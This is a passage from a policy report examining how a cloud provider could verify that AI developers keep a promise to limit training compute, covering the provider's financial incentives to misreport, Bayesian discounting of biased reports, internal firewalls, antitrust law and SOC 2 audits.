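A would probably resist clause 5 most, because it requires A to let a supplier report A's breach. Clause 4 includes a reviewer partly because competition law limits what rivals may tell one another, even when they all consent. P would have reason to resist clause 11, since cloud companies normally keep the power to change their terms and have no obligations to outsiders.

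A would need the same terms from every company that supplies it with computing, and each company that signs must be the one that holds the logs. At River Bend, Anthropic would first have to establish which company, if any, holds them.

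## What reasons does a hyperscaler have to misreport or misuse what it sees?

Even if P signs a contract to report on A every quarter, it can slant the report or exploit what it learns while preparing it. P's incentive to do either depends on how it makes its money. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, rents it computing power, takes a cut of some of its sales and builds competing models. Some of these interests give Amazon reason to protect Anthropic, while others give it reason to hold Anthropic back.

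### The money between providers and developers

The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, which reports on the amended filing for Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* and Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) report Microsoft's smaller investment in Anthropic. Game Industry Library (2026) takes Microsoft's share of OpenAI from Microsoft's quarterly filing and counts it as if all of Microsoft's holdings were ordinary shares.

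NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* gives the figure for Anthropic's commitment to Amazon. Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a Microsoft investor call transcript with a Chinese summary, gives the figure for OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft. The figures for the other two commitments come from The Indian Express. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that cloud companies keep part of what they charge for Anthropic's models. The table leaves out any dealings between Amazon and OpenAI.

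| Provider and customer | Provider's own models | Provider's stake | Customer's spending commitment | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | Nova, Titan | 14.7%, or 23.8% if Amazon converted all its loans into shares (Nov 2026) | At least $110 billion through April 2036 | Part of Claude sales made through AWS |
| Google and Anthropic | Gemini | 13.7% (Nov 2026) | $121.3 billion | Part of Claude sales made through Google Cloud |
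| Microsoft and Anthropic | MAI, Phi | Up to $5 billion pledged in Nov 2025, plus shares bought alongside the listing | $44.9 billion | Part of Claude sales made through Azure |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | MAI, Phi | About 27% (Dec 2025) | $250 billion (Oct 2025) | Reported in 2024; terms not public |

Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI is the easiest to measure. At the end of 2025, Microsoft had a $625 billion backlog of work that business customers had contracted for but not yet received. OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, or about $281 billion. The backlog has kept growing. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports a 73% rise over the year to the third quarter of 2026 but doesn't give OpenAI's share. Anthropic is plainly a major customer of Amazon and Google, but its commitments don't show what proportion of their cloud business it provides.

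Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were together worth more than $300 billion at the listing price of $83 a share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Asianet Newsable estimates that each $1 change in the share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $1.9 billion and Google's by about $1.8 billion. A 10% fall from $83 would therefore cost Amazon about $16 billion and Google about $15 billion on paper.

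Changes like these affect the providers' reported profits. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from Anthropic in the first three months of 2026. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI added $7.6 billion to its net income in the last quarter of 2025, but Microsoft reported almost no effect the next quarter.

Amazon and Google can't vote with their Anthropic shares, and Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board, but both companies have commercial influence. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through the three clouds in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

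### Clearing a customer that cheated

Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that when a provider and a developer are the same company or have close financial ties, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They gave Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic as examples, and called for extra outside scrutiny of such pairs. These ties have since grown. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by late 2024, and its more recent quarterly filing lists $18 billion, according to EconoTimes.

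A false clearance mainly harms B, along with any other developer that keeps its promise because it believes the report.

Amazon's shares in Anthropic probably give it a stronger motive to misreport than their computing contract does. Anthropic must pay Amazon the full $110 billion even if it uses less computing than planned, so a report that led Anthropic to stop training wouldn't cancel the debt. But it could lower the value of Amazon's stake, and in a bad enough case Anthropic might be unable to pay. Even then, Amazon would still have the data centres. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes an internal document in which one cloud company wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

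P could also clear A without inventing any figures. It chooses the classifier's cut-off, decides how to count chips with missing readings, and judges which odd results to investigate. If P leaned slightly in A's favour each time, it could produce a clean report in which every sentence was defensible, and B would struggle to prove wrongdoing even after reading it.

P risks its reputation, and possibly a lawsuit, if someone exposes a false clearance. Suppose an honest report would take 10% off Anthropic's share price and cost Amazon $16 billion, and a false report had a one-in-ten chance of exposure. The penalty would have to exceed $160 billion to outweigh the gain from lying, and no contractual penalty is likely to come near that. This estimate is crude, since share prices recover and companies rarely decide purely on expected value.

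The risk of losing other customers might deter Amazon from misreporting in Anthropic's favor, because its stake in Anthropic was only about 6% of Amazon's market value at the listing price. But a bank that stores its records with AWS may not care much if AWS reports too favorably on Anthropic, though it would care a great deal if AWS used a customer's private data against that customer. P's reputation with other customers therefore protects A from misuse of its data better than it protects B from a false report.

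### Accusing or delaying a rival

A provider with its own models could gain from reporting a violation that didn't happen. Microsoft, for example, supplies computing to Anthropic while owning about 27% of OpenAI and building its own MAI models. If it wrongly accused Anthropic, it might lose less on its fairly small Anthropic investment than OpenAI and MAI gained.

A would lose time and credibility, and B might abandon its own promise because it believed A had cheated. P could gain from that too, because it rents out chips, and developers would all need more of them if the agreement collapsed and they went back to training as fast as possible.

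P can also slow A down without accusing it. It might deliver chips late, ask for further checks, or report that its records are inconclusive. FTC staff raised the possibility that a provider would limit computing for developers other than its partner. They didn't find that any provider had, but they quoted one that wrote in 2023 that it couldn't meet demand even from smaller AI developers. When chips are scarce, P can blame a late delivery on the shortage, and A may be unable to disprove it.

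A is better placed to answer a false accusation, because it has its own job logs and knows what it trained. The provider's stake in A also gives it a reason not to make one. Google loses $13.7 billion for every $100 billion that Anthropic loses in value, so it would profit only if its own business gained more than that. Anthropic can also cancel its $110 billion commitment to Amazon if Amazon materially breaches the contract. A proven false accusation might qualify, depending on wording that isn't public.

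### Learning a rival's plans

P could report on A accurately and still pass what it learned to its own laboratory. Suppose P sees 60,000 of A's chips work as one group for eleven weeks and then split into many small groups. P's researchers could reasonably guess that A had finished pre-training and would release a new model soon, and P could bring forward its own launch.

A loses most from this, because P learns things that A's other competitors don't know. B may lose too if P's laboratory competes with it, but B has less reason to complain, since the report it received was true.

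The FTC's staff study has the best evidence on what providers learn from developers. In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to hand over documents on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The companies supplied information until that September, and the staff published their study in January 2025. They generally didn't name the company behind a document, and they blacked out much of the detail. They found that:

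- At least one provider saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends.
- At least one partnership placed engineers from one company inside the other. A company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.
- At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.
- One provider called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what computing infrastructure AI would need years ahead.

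The developers knew about some of these uses. One provider wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it, and another document discussed the risk of providers cloning their partners' research.

This shows that providers wanted such information and received it, but not that they took it from the machines. Most of what the staff describe came through agreements that developers had accepted in return for money and chips, and the provider was plainly entitled to use some of it. The staff add that a provider may also learn about its AI customers by monitoring their usage. They discuss what providers could do with this knowledge, but don't assess whether any company had broken the law.

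When the study came out, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned that such partnerships can "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented in a statement, as the law firm Troutman (2025) notes.

A provider is more tempted to misuse what it sees when it has its own models, and also when it shares hardware with a customer. Microsoft told investors on its call for the quarter to June 2026 that its Maia 200 chip now runs both OpenAI's models and its own MAI models. The engineers who tune that chip have an ordinary reason to know how both behave. Amazon and Anthropic also work together on Amazon's Trainium chips. In such work, it would be hard to separate helping a customer from learning from it for the provider's own benefit.

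P would risk losing customers if it were caught using A's records this way, and A could sue if the contract forbade it. But A would have trouble noticing. If P launched a competing product two months early, A couldn't tell whether P had read A's telemetry or worked faster.

### Keeping quiet to gain leverage

If P discovers that A broke its promise, P could tell A but not B, then ask A for a longer contract or a better price for A's shares. Amazon has an option to invest another $20 billion in Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit, so the two companies still have terms to settle. There is no evidence that any provider has used a customer's secrets in this way.

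B would be harmed because it wouldn't get the warning it was relying on. A would gain at first, but would then depend on P staying silent. The quarterly statement that B needs anyway would make staying silent harder, because P would have to either tell B or lie.

P can ask for more when it is harder for A to leave. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent almost two years investigating the cloud market, including how hard it is to change provider. It finished in July 2025 and recommended investigating whether Microsoft and AWS should have "strategic market status" in cloud services, according to the case page of its *Cloud services market investigation*. That status would let the CMA set rules for how they treat customers and competitors.

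The CMA's board decided on 31 March 2026 not to prioritise those investigations for now, as Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* explains. Instead, it accepted commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud) and on making their services work better with others. Tech Policy Press calls these commitments non-binding. The board also announced an investigation into Microsoft's business software, due to begin in May 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*.

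Lower egress fees would do little for Anthropic. It owes Amazon $110 billion even if it leaves. FTC staff point out that the software Anthropic uses to program Trainium chips works only with Amazon's chips, so it would also have to rewrite code to move that work elsewhere. Anthropic's contracts with other suppliers help more, because it can shift some of its work to them if Amazon becomes too demanding.

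### How much a biased report is worth

B can use Bayes' rule to work out how much less to trust a report because P might be dishonest. The rule combines B's prior belief about whether A cheated with how likely P would be to issue that report if A had cheated and how likely if A had not.

Suppose B thinks, before seeing any report, that there is a 10% chance A broke its promise in a given quarter. Suppose also that P's records reveal 95% of violations and wrongly suggest one in 3% of the quarters when A complied. These numbers are only illustrative. Out of 1,000 such quarters, A would break its promise in 100 and comply in 900. An honest P would detect 95 of the violations and miss 5. It would correctly report 873 of the compliant quarters as clean and raise false alarms in the other 27.

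P would therefore issue 878 clean reports, and A would have cheated in 5 of those quarters:

0.10 × 0.05 ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.97) ≈ 0.6%

A clean report from an honest P thus reduces B's estimate from 10% to 0.6%.

Now suppose that P hides 30% of the violations it detects. It turns about 28 of the 95 into clean reports, in addition to the 5 it missed:

0.10 × (0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × (0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) + 0.90 × 0.97) ≈ 3.7%

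The chance that A cheated despite a clean report is now more than six times as high. P can't tell its true alarms from its false ones, so it would probably hide some of each, but the chance is still 3.7% after accounting for that. If P hid every alarm, its reports would give B no information, and B's estimate of the chance that A cheated would return to 10%.

Better monitoring would barely help if P still hid 30% of the violations it found. With P detecting 99% of violations instead of 95%, a clean report would leave a 3.4% chance of cheating, compared with 0.1% if P were honest. Almost all the remaining risk comes from P's dishonesty, so B would gain far more from making P harder to corrupt than from better sensors.

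If B is willing to keep its promise as long as the chance that A cheated is below 2%, B can tolerate P hiding at most about 13% of the violations P detects. But B can't measure that share, and P may be most tempted to hide the largest violations, which matter most to B.

An accusation from a rival loses value in the same way. When an honest P reports a violation, it is right in 95 of 122 cases, or 78%. Suppose that P's laboratory competes with A, and P also accuses A in 10% of the quarters when the records look clean. That adds about 87 false accusations, and P is now right only 46% of the time. After an accusation, B should therefore still think it slightly more likely that A had not cheated.

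In these examples, a bias makes only the statements it favours less reliable. If P sometimes protects A by hiding alarms at random, its accusations are still right 78% of the time. If P sometimes invents accusations at random, the chance that A cheated despite a clean report is still only 0.6%. B could therefore believe a provider that accuses a company it has invested in, or clears one it competes with, almost as readily as an honest witness.

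Google, though, is both part-owner and rival of Anthropic. Suppose B allows for Google both hiding 30% of its alarms and inventing accusations in 10% of clean quarters. A clean report then leaves a 4% chance that Anthropic cheated, and an accusation is right only 39% of the time. B has to discount whatever Google reports, because B can't tell which of Google's interests came first that quarter.

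## Can internal firewalls and competition law contain the conflict?

P needs some of its staff to study A's records closely enough to report on them, while other staff at P build models that compete with A's. Companies usually manage this kind of conflict with a firewall, a set of rules and access controls that keeps one part of the company from seeing information another part holds. Banks, for example, use firewalls to keep merger advisers from tipping off the bank's traders.

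### Dividing provider P

P would give A's detailed records to a small reporting unit and keep them from the people who could profit from them:

```
                      A's cluster
                           |
         power, network traffic, operation counts
                           |
                           v
                    Reporting unit ----> reviewer ----> B

  ======================= firewall =======================

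    AI laboratory     investment staff     contract negotiators

  Hard to place on either side:
    chief executive, finance chief, general counsel,
    data-centre operators, network engineers,
    chip engineers, security staff
```

P first names the unit's members and gives them no work on its own models. It stores A's measurements where only the members' accounts can open them, and the system logs who opened which record and when. A member who leaves the unit must wait, perhaps a year, before joining the laboratory, so that what they remember about A's last training run is out of date. An outside monitor interviews staff, hears complaints from A and reads the logs, because recording access is useless if nobody checks the records.

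P can't easily put its top executives on one side of a firewall. The chief executive is responsible for both the cloud business and the laboratory, and decides how many chips each gets. The finance chief has to both forecast A's computing purchases and value P's shares in A. The general counsel would hear about any dispute over a report. P could show these people only A's orders and bills, but someone at the top has to settle disagreements between the unit and the rest of the company, and will learn what they are about.

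Infrastructure staff are even harder to wall off, because they need live readings to do their jobs. Data-centre operators balance the power supply, network engineers trace slow links, and security staff investigate break-ins, often for both customers and the laboratory. Chip engineers, such as those who tune Microsoft's Maia, may also work for both. Removing A's name from the readings wouldn't help much, since the people who maintain a cluster of 100,000 chips know whose it is. P could at least limit how much each employee sees. A technician who replaces a failed chip needs that chip's error record, but not a 90-day history of the whole cluster.

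### Google, Broadcom and Amazon

The table gives the terms of such firewalls in three competition cases. The terms come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2011) on Google's purchase of the flight-search company ITA, the FTC's *Decision and Order* on the chip maker Broadcom's purchase of Brocade, and the European Commission's *Cases AT.40462* (2022) on Amazon's marketplace.

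| | Google and ITA (2011) | Broadcom and Brocade (2017) | Amazon in the EU (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret held | Rival travel sites' search settings and product plans | Cisco's designs, plans and prices for network-switch chips | Marketplace sellers' unpublished sales, shipping and page-visit data |
| Main rule | Staff who develop Google's flight search may not see the settings or plans, with some exceptions | Separate building and computer system for the staff who serve Cisco | Amazon may not use the data for its own retail business |
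| Moving staff | No limit | 12-month wait before working on rival products | No waiting period described |
| Who checks | US Department of Justice (DOJ) | A monitor who reports to the FTC | An independent trustee |
| Length | 5 years | 10 years, with a monitor for at least the first 5 | 5 years |

Google bought ITA, which supplied the software behind the largest fare-comparison sites, and planned to launch its own flight search. This made Google a competitor of its own customers, much as P is. The DOJ's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2011) explains that Google could have cut off or degraded the software, or used what it learned from those sites to compete with them. The judgment let the DOJ approve or reject Google's compliance plan, inspect its records, interview its staff and demand an independent audit at Google's expense.

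But Google could move any employee to any job. Employees who relied only on "unaided memory" didn't count as having used a secret, unless they had memorised it on purpose or meant to evade the judgment. That exception may do little harm when the secret is a long list of software settings, but it would be a serious gap at P, where the most valuable secret might be a single sentence, such as "A finished pre-training in August".

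Broadcom made custom chips for Cisco's storage-network switches. When it bought Brocade, the only other maker of those switches, it held the designs of Cisco, now its sole competitor. Only named staff could enter the offices of the group that served Cisco, and each had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The FTC also wrote Broadcom's private confidentiality agreements with Cisco into its order, so it could act against a breach itself instead of leaving Cisco to sue.

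Even this order made exceptions for the kinds of staff who are hard to place on one side of a firewall at P. The 12-month wait didn't stop the head of Broadcom's custom-chip division or its corporate officers from doing their jobs. IT, cleaning and security staff could enter as long as they had no responsibility for Brocade's competing products. At P, the same exception might cover hundreds of engineers, or it might exclude them all because they also support the laboratory.

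The FTC chose the monitor with Broadcom's consent, and Broadcom paid the monitor. But the monitor owed a duty to the FTC and could see any relevant record that wasn't legally privileged. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the FTC could extend the monitor's term to as much as ten years.

Amazon shows how a firewall can consist mainly of a written policy. The company limited employees' use of confidential information to what their jobs required. In April 2020, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that staff had nevertheless used individual sellers' data to develop Amazon's own-brand products. Amazon disputed the report but opened an internal investigation. The European Commission later observed that every employee in the retail and marketplace business had technical access to the central system that held this data.

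Much of the problem came from Amazon's software, which used sellers' data to make most retail decisions, such as setting prices and managing stock, rather than from employees reading files. The 2022 commitments therefore cover software as well as staff, and combined or anonymous data as well as individual records. P has the same problem. A program that divides chips between customers and P's laboratory could detect when A's demand peaks and adjust the laboratory's schedule, without anyone at P looking at A's figures.

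Amazon first offered simply not to use the data. Outside commenters wanted controls on access or separate databases, and the Commission then required technical or manual checks on what the retail business opened. The CMA's *Decision to accept binding commitments under the Competition Act 1998 from Amazon* (2023) also lists the decisions that the data must not influence, including which products to stock and what to charge. A similar list for P might include when to release a model, how large to make its own training runs and how many chips to offer A. A monitor could then check how P made those decisions as well as who opened which files.

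None of these documents shows that its firewall worked, because the authorities wrote them before the firewalls had any record. Even a later report of no violations would be hard to interpret, since a leak that nobody notices looks the same as no leak. The evidence on Amazon's earlier policy is clearer, and it suggests that a ban does little while the whole business can open the files. (Amazon disagreed with the Commission's concerns, and neither the Commission nor the CMA made a final finding that it had broken the law.)

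### Which risks a firewall reduces

A firewall should help most against the risk that P's laboratory learns A's plans, because that risk depends on information moving from one group to another. Executives and engineers who work between the groups could still pass information on, but they would have to break a rule and hide it, whereas without a firewall P's laboratory could gain this advantage routinely.

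A firewall gives some protection against false accusations, because the laboratory's staff, who have the most to gain from accusing A, would no longer see the records or help decide which odd readings count as suspicious. But P could still slow A down, because the staff who schedule chip deliveries don't need any of A's secrets to deliver late.

A firewall could also make it harder for P to trade silence about a violation for a better contract. If the unit sends its findings straight to the reviewer, P's negotiators won't know about a violation before the reviewer does. The firewall also has to keep the findings from the chief executive until the reviewer has them, or the chief executive could tell the negotiators.

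A firewall does very little to prevent false clearance. P's shares in A belong to the whole company, so the reporting unit has the same financial interest in A as every other unit. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about $16 billion, or roughly 0.6% of Amazon's market value at the listing price. If Amazon's share price fell by the same proportion, an employee with $500,000 in Amazon shares would lose about $3,000. The unit's members therefore have little personal reason to lie, and pressure to do so is more likely to come from executives who answer for the $16 billion.

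Those executives could influence the unit without seeing any of A's records. They could tell it to be lenient about missing readings, cut its budget after an awkward report, or promote the analyst who finds innocent explanations. A firewall that keeps records inside the unit doesn't block these pressures from outside. In the earlier example, where P hid 30% of the violations it found, a clean report would still leave a 3.7% chance that A had cheated, even with a perfect firewall.

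A firewall might even make a false clearance safer for P. If Google cleared an Anthropic run that broke the limit, for example, Google DeepMind's researchers would have good reason to object and the expertise to recognise the violation, but the firewall would keep them from seeing the evidence. B would still want the firewall, because A is unlikely to agree to any reports without it, but B shouldn't treat it as evidence that the reports are true.

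P could add rules that protect the unit's judgement as well as A's secrets. It could set the classifier's cut-off and the rule for handling missing readings before the quarter starts, forbid managers from discussing findings with the unit, and let the monitor veto the dismissal of the unit's head. The three precedents don't show how to do this, because none of them required a company to report truthfully on its customer to the customer's competitor.

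### When P passes information between rivals

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. Competitors can break these laws by exchanging information, even without discussing prices, because companies that know one another's plans have less reason to compete hard. If B learned that A's next model was a year away, B could postpone its own release or a planned price cut.

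If P tells A and B about each other's computing, it acts as the hub of a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which competitors share information through a third party rather than directly. In 2023 the DOJ sued Agri Stats, a data company, alleging that its detailed reports let competing meat processors exchange information about prices and output. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings and supplied sales data for cartels of chemical producers, although it made no chemicals itself. P therefore couldn't assume it was safe just because it only passed on information about what others had done.

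P's position is more awkward than theirs, since its own laboratory competes with A and B and would be a third rival with access to the information. The FTC had a similar worry about Broadcom. It feared that access to Cisco's secrets would lead to misuse and also make it easier for the two switch makers to coordinate instead of competing. P's firewall would thus also help it comply with competition law.

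American companies have little official guidance on exchanges like this. In 2023 the DOJ and the FTC withdrew a set of health-care policy statements that other industries had used as a rule of thumb. Under those statements, the agencies treated a survey of prices or costs as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. A quarterly report on A would have failed that test, since all the data would be A's.

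The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but hadn't issued one by July, according to the newsletter aicentral, in *The "Safety" Cartel*. The nearest remaining guide is a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the statement covers technical warnings, such as the signature of an attack, but not prices, output or business plans. A's training schedule is much closer to a business plan than to a technical warning.

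In the EU, the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors still apply. They say that an exchange of information between companies can be unlawful even if it goes through a third party, and they treat recent or forward-looking data about a particular company as more sensitive than old or combined data. They also describe safeguards, such as a trustee who receives the details and passes on only what the parties need.

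### A yes-or-no answer or the full figures

P could tell B that A averaged 35% of peak speed and ran 60,000 chips as one group for eleven weeks before splitting them up. From this, B could estimate A's spending and software efficiency, and guess when A's next model will appear. If P says only that its records show A stayed within the limit, B learns that none of A's runs on P's machines reached 5×10²⁶ FLOP. B needs that fact to decide whether to keep its own promise, but it helps B far less with pricing or planning a release.

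B could still learn too much if it could ask more than one such question. Suppose B knows that A's largest run was somewhere between zero and 10²⁷ FLOP and may ask P whether it was above or below any figure B chooses. Each answer halves the range, so after ten answers B would know the size of the run to within about 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement therefore has to set one threshold and one reporting date and prevent B from adding more.

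An inconclusive answer also reveals something about A's training, because it suggests that A may have been training heavily on most of its cluster. The reviewer could give fewer inconclusive answers by asking A for more evidence before telling B anything, but it couldn't safely answer "yes" when the evidence remained inconclusive.

B would learn less about A's next move from a report that arrives after the quarter has ended than from a live warning, so competition law favours late, sparse reports. But if A broke the limit in the first week, B might go on holding back for nearly three months before it found out. One compromise would be to give the reviewer continuous access and let it contact B early only about a clear violation.

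### An agreement to limit training

Even if B learned only "yes", A and B would still have agreed to limit what they do. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could characterise such agreements as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation. US courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they caused harm. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

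It is unclear which approach a court would take to a limit on training runs. A and B could argue that a training run isn't a product and that they would still compete on price, on quality and on anything they could build under the limit. A critic could reply that larger runs are one of the main ways to make a better model, so a limit on them would also limit quality.

A good safety reason might not be enough to defend the limit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. A and B would therefore do better to argue that their limit leaves most competition intact than to argue that competition in AI is too dangerous.

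P's reports might make the agreement look more suspicious to competition authorities. Cartels often collapse because their members can't tell who is cheating, so the authorities pay attention to any system for checking. B wants P's statement so that it can check for cheating.

Each developer can slow down on its own with much less legal risk, as Mondaq points out. Anthropic didn't need OpenAI's consent to delay its training by six weeks, and it could ask Amazon to confirm the delay publicly. But OpenAI would have promised nothing in return, so Anthropic would be the only one disadvantaged by waiting.

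### Do AI companies need an exemption?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rival developers to coordinate a slower pace. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also saw no need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to the Associated Press.

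Lehane and Amodei may disagree less than it seems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* says the three companies' talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety rather than a broader agreement to slow or stop development. Discussing how to contain a dangerous model is legally quite different from agreeing on the largest model anyone may train.

Current and former officials have mostly opposed a special antitrust exemption. Speaking for himself, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called for deep suspicion of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors. Mondaq reports that Lina Khan, his predecessor, considers existing law sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work, so it needs no exemption.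 Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and the DOJ is reportedly considering new guidance.

Smaller companies worry about who would set the limits. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, objected that a few powerful developers in one country would decide how fast the technology should advance. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts in Washington. A limit of 5×10²⁶ FLOP might not affect a small company at first, since it can't afford such a run anyway. It would matter more if the large developers also agreed on standards that only they could meet.

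In the Senate, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. Bloomberg's source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. As described, the exemption wouldn't cover a limit on ordinary training runs or P's reports about them. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

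Kanter is probably right that existing law allows developers to warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models. A joint limit that P checks is much riskier. A and B could describe their plan to the DOJ and ask for a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. But the letter wouldn't bind state governments, the EU or private claimants, who can sue for three times their losses.

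A US statute could remove the threat of federal, state and private antitrust claims, but not of claims in Europe. Congress could make that protection depend on P keeping its firewall and giving B only the yes-or-no answer.

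## What would an independent audit of the provider's statement add?

A firewall does little to stop P from clearing a customer that cheated, but an independent accountant could make that harder by checking P's statement before B relies on it. In the earlier example, P hid 30% of the violations it detected, and a clean report left a 3.7% chance that A had cheated. If the accountant caught half of the violations that P tried to hide, that chance would fall to 2.2%. The accountant would have to catch slightly more than 55% of them to bring the chance below the 2% that B was willing to accept.

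Cloud companies already pay for independent audits, but those audits don't cover violations of this kind. B would need one designed to detect them.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Large companies often demand a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report before they buy a cloud service. An independent accountant writes the report after examining the service company's controls, which are the procedures and technical safeguards that help the company keep its promises. A typical control is removing a departing employee's access to customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these examinations.

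*Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the parts of a report. The company describes its system, and its management asserts in writing that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. An accountant then gives an opinion on management's claims, judging the controls against published criteria for security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which means roughly that the system processes data completely and accurately.

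In a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the company's controls were suitably designed on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, as A-LIGN's *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting* explains, and includes the accountant's tests and their results. A's promise covers a whole quarter, so a Type 1 report on P would be of little use to B.

Auditors usually test a sample rather than every record. Suppose P's staff opened A's records 10,000 times in a quarter and broke the access rules in 1% of cases. If the auditor checked 60 of those occasions at random, it would have a 55% chance of finding no violation. A larger sample would help, but sampling works best for mistakes that happen often and is a poor way to find one forbidden training run.

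When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide, lists cause, frequency and severity among the things to consider about an exception. An auditor can report exceptions and still give a favourable opinion, so B would need to read the exceptions as well as the opinion. It might not matter to B that P closed one former employee's account a day late, but it would matter if P's power meters had been off for a week.

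A company can also leave its subcontractors out of the audit. Under the "carve-out" method, the company describes what a subcontractor does and which controls it expects the subcontractor to have, but the auditor doesn't examine those controls, as the accounting firm Schneider Downs explains. If P rents a building and the landlord runs the power meters, P could exclude those meters from its audit this way, while the "inclusive" method would cover them.

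Some controls are the customer's responsibility. For example, P may assume that A protects its own passwords. This is normally sensible, but if P's figures came from a monitoring program inside A's operating system, P's controls would depend on A running that program honestly.

A SOC 2 report therefore covers P's system and controls. Even a flawless report would not show how many FLOP A used or whether A trained a model, but it could support P's statement indirectly. An accountant could test P's firewall under the confidentiality criteria and, if P had committed to accurate metering, test its metering controls under the processing integrity criteria. B would then know that P's meters probably worked, but would still not know what they had recorded.

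B might not even be allowed to see the report. It is meant for P and others who understand the system well enough, such as customers, prospective customers, regulators, and business partners whom the system exposes to risk. B would qualify if it rented chips from P, but perhaps not if it only competed with P's customer. AICPA's standards also include a "SOC for Cybersecurity" report, which is suitable for general readers and gives an opinion without listing the auditor's tests. That format would suit B better, but the report would still cover the wrong subject.

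### Who pays the auditor?

In an ordinary audit, P would hire the accountant and decide which services to include and whether to leave out subcontractors. P might not rehire an accountant who was too strict.

The 2026 allegations against Delve, a start-up that sells software and services for passing SOC 2 audits, concern an extreme version of this problem. In *Delve*, an anonymous accuser, DeepDelver (2026), alleged that the company faked evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, which the audit firms simply approved. Corporate Compliance Insights reports a further allegation, based on a leaked spreadsheet, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

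Delve's founders deny providing fake audits. According to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, they blame a malicious actor who bought Delve's service under false pretences, took internal data and misrepresented it. But they admitted that Delve "grew too fast" and fell short of its own standard, and they offered every customer a free new audit. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that backed Delve, parted ways with it.

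The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations against an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises action against any members who broke professional standards and says it refers unlicensed firms to state regulators.

None of this proves that Delve faked audits. The similarity between the reports is suggestive, but Delve says every compliance company uses templates for its customers' policies, and auditors reuse standard wording too. Identical test results from hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain.

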